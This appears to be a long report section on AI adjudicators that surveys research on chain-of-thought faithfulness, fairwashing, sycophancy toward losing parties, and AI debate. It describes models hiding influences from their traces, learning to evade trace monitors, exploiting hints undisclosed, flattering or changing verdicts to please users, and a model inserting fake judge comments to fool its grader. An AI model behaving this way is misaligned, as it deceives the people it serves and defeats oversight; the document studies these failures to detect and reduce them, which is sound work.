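Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. In some cases the answer format may be the reason, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a one-line reply has no room for an acknowledgement. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise reports that reading traces can reveal misbehaviour far better than reading actions and outputs alone. An auditor of the adjudicator should therefore ask for the traces as well as the letters.

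Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses experiments on three fairly small models to argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Such a trace may still contain the steps that led to the answer, as the nine-year calculation did. This defence seems fair if the reader wants to check the calculation, but it doesn't help a reader looking for bias, who needs to know what the model left out.

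Hidden influences may be especially hard to catch when they lead to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In the carpet case, the landlord's tone was a helpful hint in this sense, because it pushed the adjudicator towards the correct $600.

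Traces will probably become less revealing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control their traces. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their traces. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

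### Rewarding a trace for how it looks

Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding traces for looking good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the landlord's tone sways the adjudicator in 20 cases out of 100, and that it admits this in the traces of 15. If the developer deducts points for each admission during training, the adjudicator can raise its score either by ignoring the tone or by no longer mentioning it. Both changes earn the same reward, and leaving out a sentence is often easier to learn. If the adjudicator only learns to leave it out, the tone will still sway it in 20 cases, but the developer will no longer be able to find any of them by reading the traces.

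In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher cites work by his colleague Bowen Baker suggesting that this does happen when developers base rewards on a monitor of the traces. But a small amount of such training may do little damage. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still tries to avoid grading traces because it expects that enough of this pressure would degrade them.

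Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. The same model writes the trace and the answer, so habits it learns for the answer may spread to the trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the reasons for concern. Rewarding only the answer can also teach a model to do things it doesn't disclose. According to Young, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

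Persuasiveness is a particularly bad reward for getting an AI to give its real reasons. Few tenants would be persuaded by a letter in which the AI admitted that the landlord's spelling helped decide the case, so a developer who rewards the tenant's assent penalises the admission an auditor most needs. If the reward covers the trace, the auditor loses the best source of evidence. If it covers only the letter, the trace may stay informative for longer, but the letter will become a worse guide to how the case was decided.

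Other rewards can make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's own output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information in the trace = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

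If the adjudicator orders $450 in half of a set of similar cases and $600 in the other half, a trace that always reveals the amount in advance carries one bit of information about the order, while a trace of pleasantries carries none. The method improved monitorability in three models with degraded traces, including one that its developers had trained against a monitor. In models whose traces were not degraded, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

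This reward is much better suited to faithfulness than persuasiveness is, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A trace that divides by nine is enough to predict a $600 order perfectly, whether or not it includes the model's real reason for choosing nine.

### Fairwashing

Because explaining a decision is not the same as justifying it, an operator can make an unfair system look fair by fitting a fair-looking explanation to a model that decides on unfair grounds. Researchers call this fairwashing.

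Suppose two tenants ruin identical three-year-old carpets that cost $900 each. An AI adjudicator charges the tenant with a local name $450 and the tenant with a foreign name $600. It tells the first that such carpets last six years and the second that they last nine. Both lifespans are defensible and both calculations are correct, and neither tenant sees the other's letter. Each might accept the reasons they received, and even a conscientious auditor reading one letter at a time would find nothing wrong. An auditor could discover the bias by comparing the two cases, or by changing the name in one and rerunning it.

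An operator can fairwash a model without inventing an explanation, by publishing whichever available one looks best. To explain models that are too complex to inspect directly, researchers often use methods such as LIME, which changes the input slightly, records how the output changes, and builds a simple model that approximates the complex one near that input. Metikoš and van Domselaar, in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that many plausible but contradictory explanations can fit the same model. They give the example of a court profiling system that sorts litigants by ethnicity but is officially explained to them as unbiased.

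A partial remedy is to have something other than the language model do the calculation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a problem into code and a computer runs it, so the answer has to follow from the written steps. An adjudicator built this way could calculate $600 only from the figures it had entered, but it could still choose nine years for one tenant and six for another. To prevent that, the operator would also have to fix the lifetimes in a published table.

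### Rights to an explanation in European law

European law gives some losing parties a right to an explanation, but it's unclear how faithful the explanation has to be. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the law as of December 2025. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the right comes from several articles read together. In its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision mechanism works, and held that the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision.

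The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions. It could cover a $600 order that the adjudicator issued by itself, but not one that a court judge made after reading the adjudicator's analysis. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers systems that help court judges research and interpret the facts or the law, and entitles the person affected to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

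Neither law settles whether a plausible approximation of the real reasons is enough. A tenant could receive the depreciation sum as one of the "main elements of the decision" and never learn about the tone. Developers have cited trade secrets to resist requests for explanations. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a reasoned judgment, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what this means for AI systems in courts.

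### Does the losing party need the real reasons?

Some scholars think that good public reasons are enough. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand full transparency from AI systems apply a double standard, because judges don't disclose their true motives either. A judge's mood or upbringing may affect a ruling, but the parties argue about the facts and reasons in the judgment, and an appeal court reviews those. On this view, a tenant who can dispute the nine years and the price of the carpet has what they need to take part in the argument. Metikoš and van Domselaar connect this position with theories that value legal procedure because it treats people as rational agents. Even these theories don't permit an operator to make up an explanation, but they can accept a plausible approximation.

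The opposing argument is that people can't effectively contest a decision without knowing its real basis. A tenant who receives an unfaithful explanation may spend the whole appeal on something that hardly affected the outcome. They might find a receipt showing that the carpet was four years old and get the bill reduced to $500, while the adjudicator goes on trusting calm landlords. Metikoš and van Domselaar agree. They want explanations to be faithful and specific to the case, and warn that explanations could otherwise become "procedural sedatives", which make a procedure feel fair while the injustice continues.

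The comparison with court judges is strongest when the public reasons settle the result. If a published table gives the carpet a useful life of nine years and everyone agrees on its price and age, the tenant owes $600 whatever else influenced the adjudicator. But if anything from eight to nine years is reasonable, the same reasons support both $562.50 and $600. The adjudicator's letter can show that $600 is within the range, but not why the adjudicator chose the top of it. If the landlord's tone influenced that choice, the tenant has a legitimate complaint that they could never discover from the letter.

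Court judges and AI models also differ in two practical ways. A court judge who favors polite landlords affects the cases in one courtroom, whereas an operator may use the same biased model for thousands of disputes. An operator can also have a model decide a case again in minutes, with no memory of the first hearing and the parties' tones reversed, which nobody can do with a court judge. It is fair to ask more of a model because it is so much easier to test.

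The tenant doesn't have to be the one who does the testing. Critics of explanation rights speak of a "transparency fallacy" because most litigants and their lawyers couldn't find a technical fault even in a faithful account of the system. Kolářová and Schmude think that institutions should be responsible for checking whether automated decisions are legitimate, and that affected people should have a simple way to trigger a review. A tenant who suspects that the landlord's manner decided the case would then only have to say so, and the operator would have to rerun the case with the tones swapped and disclose the result.

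## Sycophancy when a model addresses the person it rules against

The identity of the reader, like the landlord's tone, is irrelevant but can sway an AI adjudicator. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell the person it addresses what that person wants to hear. Researchers have mostly studied it in chatbots that advise one person about a conflict with another. When the person being advised is in the wrong, the chatbot has much the same task as an adjudicator writing to the losing tenant.

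### Four ways to please the tenant

An adjudicator can win the tenant's approval honestly by conceding the three years of wear and explaining the sum more clearly, but there are also four worse ways to win it.

A model can change its verdict to please the person it rules against. Suppose a tenant should pay a landlord $600 for a damaged carpet. If the model decides that such carpets last only six years, it can order the tenant to pay $450 instead. The landlord then loses $150 so that the tenant will like the letter explaining the ruling.

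It can blur the verdict:

> Both of you make fair points about the carpet. A contribution of up to $600 might be one way to resolve this.

It can drop the finding of fault:

> Carpets don't last for ever, and these things happen in any tenancy. The amount payable is $600.

The sum is right, but the letter leaves out the reason the tenant owes it, which is that they ruined the carpet.

Finally, it can flatter:

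> You obviously took great care of the flat, and your statement was unusually thoughtful. You owe $600 for the damage to the carpet.

The verdict and the finding of fault both survive here, but the adjudicator has no evidence for either compliment.

An adjudicator can often be sycophantic without writing anything false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy, including leaving out a concern because it would be uncomfortable to raise, hedging in a way that signals agreement but can be denied later, and sounding as certain as the user does.

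### What models tell people who are in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 AI models with people's judgements. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

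The most relevant part of the comparison used 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

These posts come close to testing how a model addresses a losing party. The writer gives their own side of the story and hopes to hear that they were right, but the forum has judged them wrong, and a candid model has to tell them so. However, the models were given only the writer's account, without the forum's verdict, whereas an adjudicator reads both sides. The forum can also be wrong, although the results held when the researchers used other people's judgements as the baseline.

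Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Nobody told them what the forum had decided. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a sycophantic or a critical model. All of them then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was, on a seven-point scale, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one:

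| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply. Neither the style of the reply nor the label significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

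People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. They rated the quality of its replies 9–15% higher, trusted it somewhat more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", although its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from sycophancy making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them reconsider. If criticism caused much of the difference, people may be fairly willing to accept an unwelcome judgement. The tendency to read neutral replies as approval also suggests that a tenant who gets a vague verdict, such as that both sides make fair points, may well conclude that they have won.

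The question an operator asks the tenant therefore affects which kind of letter scores well. If the amount is fixed and the operator asks whether $600 is right, leaving out the finding of fault could lower the score, because the tenant would be more convinced that they did nothing wrong. If the operator asks whether the letter was good or trustworthy, leaving it out would probably raise the score. If the adjudicator can change the amount, it can score well on both questions by agreeing with the tenant.

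### What models think and what they tell the user

A model that clears someone the forum condemned may be disagreeing with the forum rather than being sycophantic. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum and asked for comments on the narrator's actions, using five wordings of the request and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent each post again as a message from the user, with no other instruction.

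Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94% of the posts, but withheld 27.7% of those judgements (about 52 of 188) when it answered the user. GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. The models much less often cleared the narrator and then criticised the user. Claude never did this, and the other two did it in no more than 4% of the posts where they could have.

In one example, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college, told nobody, and pressured the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant got 18 years. The model called the juror's conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal when asked about the juror as a third party, but when the juror was the user, it wrote that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

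Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the researchers asked for an evaluation in only one condition. An adjudicator always knows that it has to decide, so these rates may be too high for adjudicators.

Models withheld judgement even more often when they knew something about the user's mood. Telling them that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3, and even joy by 7.8. On a second set of posts, which contained unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with an opinion rarely switched to endorsing it, but with an unhappy user they more often stopped taking a position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. A tenant who mentions having just lost their job gives an AI adjudicator a good reason to consider instalments, but may also unknowingly make it less likely to say plainly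 that the tenant ruined the carpet.

### The same dispute from the other side

Researchers can also detect sycophancy by having both parties ask the same question. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with users who said the opposite. The model had a stable preference for books, but it would have looked sycophantic if only the first group had been tested.

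In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 1,591 disputes. They started with posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the viewpoint of the person who was at fault. The models had to say of each narrator whether they were in the wrong:

moral sycophancy rate = disputes in which the model clears both narrators ÷ all disputes

The average score for 11 models was 48%. A model can take any moral view of a dispute and still score zero, as long as its view doesn't depend on who is asking. An operator could test the carpet adjudicator this way by submitting the case once as the tenant and once as the landlord. If it tells the tenant that $450 is plenty and the landlord that $750 is the least they deserve, it is telling at least one of them what they want to hear instead of the truth.

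A retelling can change the facts as well as the viewpoint. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a better-controlled design that is also closer to adjudication. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, loans and shared flats, and showed the model both parties' full accounts each time. They changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, favoured the user's side in every dispute. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side on average, though it leaned against the user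 in a minority of disputes. The label's average effect on GPT-4.1 was about large enough to raise the chance of siding with a party from 1% to 99%.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not solve the problem. Qwen stayed heavily biased towards the user, while GPT-4.1 became biased against them. A tenant who loses because the adjudicator overcorrects for sycophancy has as good a complaint as a landlord who loses because it favours the tenant.

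Sycophancy also depends on how people reach the model. Researchers usually test models through programming interfaces meant for developers, while most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the two-sided test on 1,000 disputes through both programming and consumer interfaces. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often through its consumer interface. DeepSeek's rate fell from 82.3% through the programming interface to 43% through the consumer one. An operator should therefore test the adjudicator as tenants will encounter it, including any instructions to be warm and supportive.

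### When the tenant argues back

Once the letter arrives, the tenant can reply. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied what happens when a user disputes a model's answer. They found multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, where one of eight models disagreed with another model. They then showed the first model the other's reasoning, either as a rebuttal from the user or alongside its own answer for a neutral comparison. The first model's original answer was right in about half the cases, so changing it was often correct.

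They also tried rebuttals that gave only an answer. One was formal and asked the model to weigh the suggested answer against its own analysis. The other was a casual assertion, such as "The answer should be C." Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 24.6 |
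| User's rebuttal, with reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21.1 |
| User's rebuttal, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 15.2 |
| User's rebuttal, casual, answer only | 76% | 93% | 17.1 |

Models abandoned right answers more often when the same argument came from the user than when it appeared in a neutral side-by-side comparison. This is a difference of degree, since models still yielded fairly often in the comparison, and GPT-4o mini yielded more often there. The most worrying result is that models abandoned three quarters of their right answers after a casual assertion with no reason given, though some may have treated it as an instruction rather than an opinion. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may yield less often.

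An adjudicator that never changed its mind would be no better. Suppose the tenant answers that $600 is ridiculous and that they have rented for twenty years without a complaint. Neither point affects what the carpet was worth, so the order should stand. But if the tenant encloses a receipt showing that the carpet was four years old, the adjudicator should reduce the order to $500. The adjudicator can tell these cases apart by asking whether the new material, whoever supplied it, would have changed the order if it had been in the file from the start.

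*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a test of current models. A simulated user talks with the model for ten turns and keeps pressing for the answer they want. The model fails if it gives in to insistence, distress or status, or if it ignores good new evidence. Eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations. On average they gave in to pressure in a third of them, and almost all the failures came after the first reply. The researchers found no case of a model refusing to update on good evidence. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but they suggest that a tenant who keeps writing back has a fair chance of getting the model to give way without offering a new argument.

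Pulipaka and colleagues also distinguish empathy from capitulation. An adjudicator can acknowledge that $600 is a lot of money to find at short notice and still say that the tenant owes it. Earlier tests, including *ELEPHANT*, sometimes counted such acknowledgements as sycophancy. Doing both seems difficult for models. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failure rate in a separate set of 110 conversations about acknowledging the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth worked better, reducing Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9% with almost no failures of empathy, although the researchers had tuned the prompt on their own scoring rules.

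### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people choose over alternatives. If people like agreement, the model learns to agree. Participants in the *Science* experiments preferred sycophantic replies, which fits this explanation, and *ELEPHANT* found that existing collections of preferred answers reward sycophancy.

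*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Its three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes users' opinions, and protects users' self-image.

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate many examples of good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that by the end of this stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The fine-tuning examples were about as sycophantic as the preference data, but there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

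This is good evidence that a developer can't get rid of sycophancy just by skipping preference training. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences don't cause sycophancy. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples, so the small models may have picked up its effects from them. In all three families, the preferred answers also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity. OLMo 3's largest increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning after preference training, so later stages can still affect sycophancy.

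Both explanations could be partly right. A model may learn to be agreeable mainly by imitation, then become more agreeable if developers reward approval. An adjudicator built from an existing model would start with that tendency, and rewarding the tenant's approval would probably strengthen it.

### Fixing the verdict first

A developer could respond by separating the decision from the letter. One copy of the model would decide the case without knowing whom it will address, and another would then explain the result to the tenant.

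Christian and Mazor tried something similar. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", got a verdict from a copy of the model that couldn't tell which party was the user, and passed that verdict to a copy that could. This made the answers much less sycophantic. But GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and only 76% when it didn't, even though the researchers had told it to disregard which side was the user's. Qwen showed a similar pattern. The blind verdict therefore has to be binding. For example, ordinary software could insert the $600 into the letter, so that the model writing it can't change the verdict to please the tenant.

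Stating the order first only partly prevents the adjudicator from blurring its ruling. If the letter begins "You must pay $600 by 1 March", the tenant will know what the order is. But the adjudicator can still write in the next paragraph that there are strong arguments on both sides and that many people would see the matter differently, which leaves the tenant unsure whether it believes its own decision.

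The model can also still leave out the finding of fault, because a letter can say "these things happen" whatever the sum is. The developer could set the findings in advance along with the sum, and require every letter to state that the tenant ruined the carpet, that it was three years old and that it should have lasted nine. This would catch a missing finding, but not one that the rest of the letter plays down.

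Holding the verdict fixed doesn't stop a model from flattering the person it rules against. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user as separate behaviours, and a model that can't do the first may still do the second. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise have separate rules for undeserved praise and for burying the conclusion, because a model can do either while its main judgement is sound.

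The separation also has a drawback. A model that has to defend a fixed $600 can't change the result while writing, as Patricia Wald's colleagues sometimes did, so it will probably write the best letter it can even for a bad order. Blinding hides only which party the model is addressing. If the landlord's calm tone swayed the first copy, the second will pass on the mistake.

The operator can recover some of what this loses by letting the writing model send a case back if it gives a specific reason, and by applying the same rule to the tenant's reply. Kim and Khashabi suggest that someone who wants to correct a model should start a new session and present the competing answers for evaluation. For the tenant with the receipt, a fresh copy of the model would get the original order and the new evidence, without being told which party sent it. If the fresh copy sets the carpet's age at four years,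 the tenant gets a new order for $500. If the tenant has only complained again that $600 is ridiculous, the order stays the same.

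## What AI debate shows about persuasion and truth

A fresh copy of the model can consider a receipt if the tenant sends one, but many tenants won't know which evidence matters. The operator could instead have a second AI system look for faults in the $600 order and argue against it in front of a judge. Researchers call this debate, and they have tested it far more than they have tested persuasion of the losing party. Their results help show when a persuasive argument is also true.

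### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Two AI systems see a question, such as how much the tenant owes.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
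5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the developer can drop the debate and use a system's opening answer by itself.

The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because a capable opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure at any point, so the debate should end only when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

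A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of disagreement. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't check the total, but can check whether any one number is prime. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. Computer scientists write a two-step debate about a question *q* as

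∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In a debate where Alice makes one statement and Bob replies once, Alice can win if there is some statement *x* that the judge *H* will accept whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each extra turn adds another "some statement" or "whatever reply" to this condition. With perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since people make mistakes and AI systems don't play perfectly.

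They also ran a small experiment in which two programs disagreed about a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't forge them. A debate about the carpet's age needs similar evidence, such as a receipt, or the judge has only the two sides' claims to go on.

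Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In many experiments the researchers assign the system its answer, which is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback, where a person scores what a model has written without hearing from an opponent. Consultancy also resembles the adjudicator's letter to the tenant.

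Under the losing-party criterion, the adjudicator has to persuade the person who has a reason to resist. In AI debate, by contrast, the judge has nothing at stake, and the opponent gains nothing by being persuaded. A debater who privately concludes that the other side is right is still rewarded more for objecting than for conceding. Debate experiments can therefore show whether objections help a third party find the truth, but not whether the objector's own change of mind would be a sign of it.

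### Early experiments

Experiments between 2022 and 2024 had mixed results, which depended largely on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had human debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2024 for AI debaters with weaker AI judges, and found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments. But when Zachary Kenton and others let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. In *Training Language Models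 to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that training models to debate, rather than using existing models, could make judges more accurate.

### Judges who start out wrong

The tenant already has an opinion about the carpet, so a judge without one is a poor model of the tenant. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer by recording what their judges believed beforehand. They asked people recruited online about ten developments in science and technology, and kept 507 responses. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one.

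They then chose between two more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally lean towards the false one.

Some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three statements of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two statements, which might be the false one. Everyone then answered again. The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report:

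| | Right before | Right after | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 10 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 16 |

Debate led people to correct about a third of their wrong answers and abandon about a tenth of their right ones. Consultancy changed people's minds more often, but moved them away from the truth about as readily as towards it. Among people who started with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after debate and fell from 38% to 34% after consultancy.

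This is encouraging for debate, but the improvement was modest, and people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The debate group had also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve, and the rise among those with the false general belief was not statistically significant by itself.

The consultancy result is a reason to be wary of one-sided justifications. A tenant who disagrees with the order and reads only the adjudicator's case for it is in much the same position as a participant with a consultant. An adjudicator is presumably right more than half the time, so its letters would lead more tenants to the truth than the consultant did. But that would be because its verdicts were more often right, since the letters could apparently persuade people just as well of wrong verdicts, as happened in many of the persuasion experiments without an opponent. An operator who asked people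 how sure they now felt would have preferred the consultant to a debate, because the consultant raised confidence more. The tenant's equivalent of a debate would be an order accompanied by the best case against it, written by a system that gains from finding faults.

The participants had no money at stake, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that few people know much about, so a tenant would probably be harder to persuade in either direction.

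When Carro and colleagues asked people about a different fact within the same subject after the debate, 58% answered correctly, which could be due to chance. When the debate was about the same question, 61% of participants were right, rising to 74% among those whose confidence was at least 75. The researchers also put participants in groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

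### Replacing the human judge with a model

People are too slow and expensive to judge every exchange in training, so developers would like to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less than human ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already.

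Models were also instructed to hold the true or the false general belief, to make them more like the human participants. Most of these judges were hard to persuade. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of the specific questions right before reading the debate and 8% after. With the true belief, it rose from 91% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction and went from 4% to 20% with the false belief. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for strong enough reasons, so some of this resistance may just come from following the first instruction. Either way, a developer who tells a model to play a sceptical tenant shouldn't assume that it will be persuaded when a real tenant would be.

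In another set of tests, panels of three or seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, 25.8% of the minority judges who were right gave up their answer, and 17.7% of those who were wrong adopted the right one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where the figures with seven judges were 11.1% and 27.8%, though these judges were also assigned different personalities. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges.

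If several copies of the adjudicator discuss each order until they agree, the discussion could easily eliminate the only correct opinion, for example when only one copy has detected that the carpet was more than three years old. Carro and colleagues found that requiring a consensus reduced the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49% to 44%, and that counting separate votes worked better.

### Training with an opponent

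During training, a model produces many answers for the same judge, so it has many chances to learn what fools that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate opponent prevents this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the reward.

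In the single-player version, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic called Bob, who tried to show that the solution was wrong. The judge considered each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of them, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In general:

Alice's reward = *r*, the share of votes that accept the solution

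Bob's reward = 1 − *r*

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her answers fell.

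With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held steady after it peaked. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

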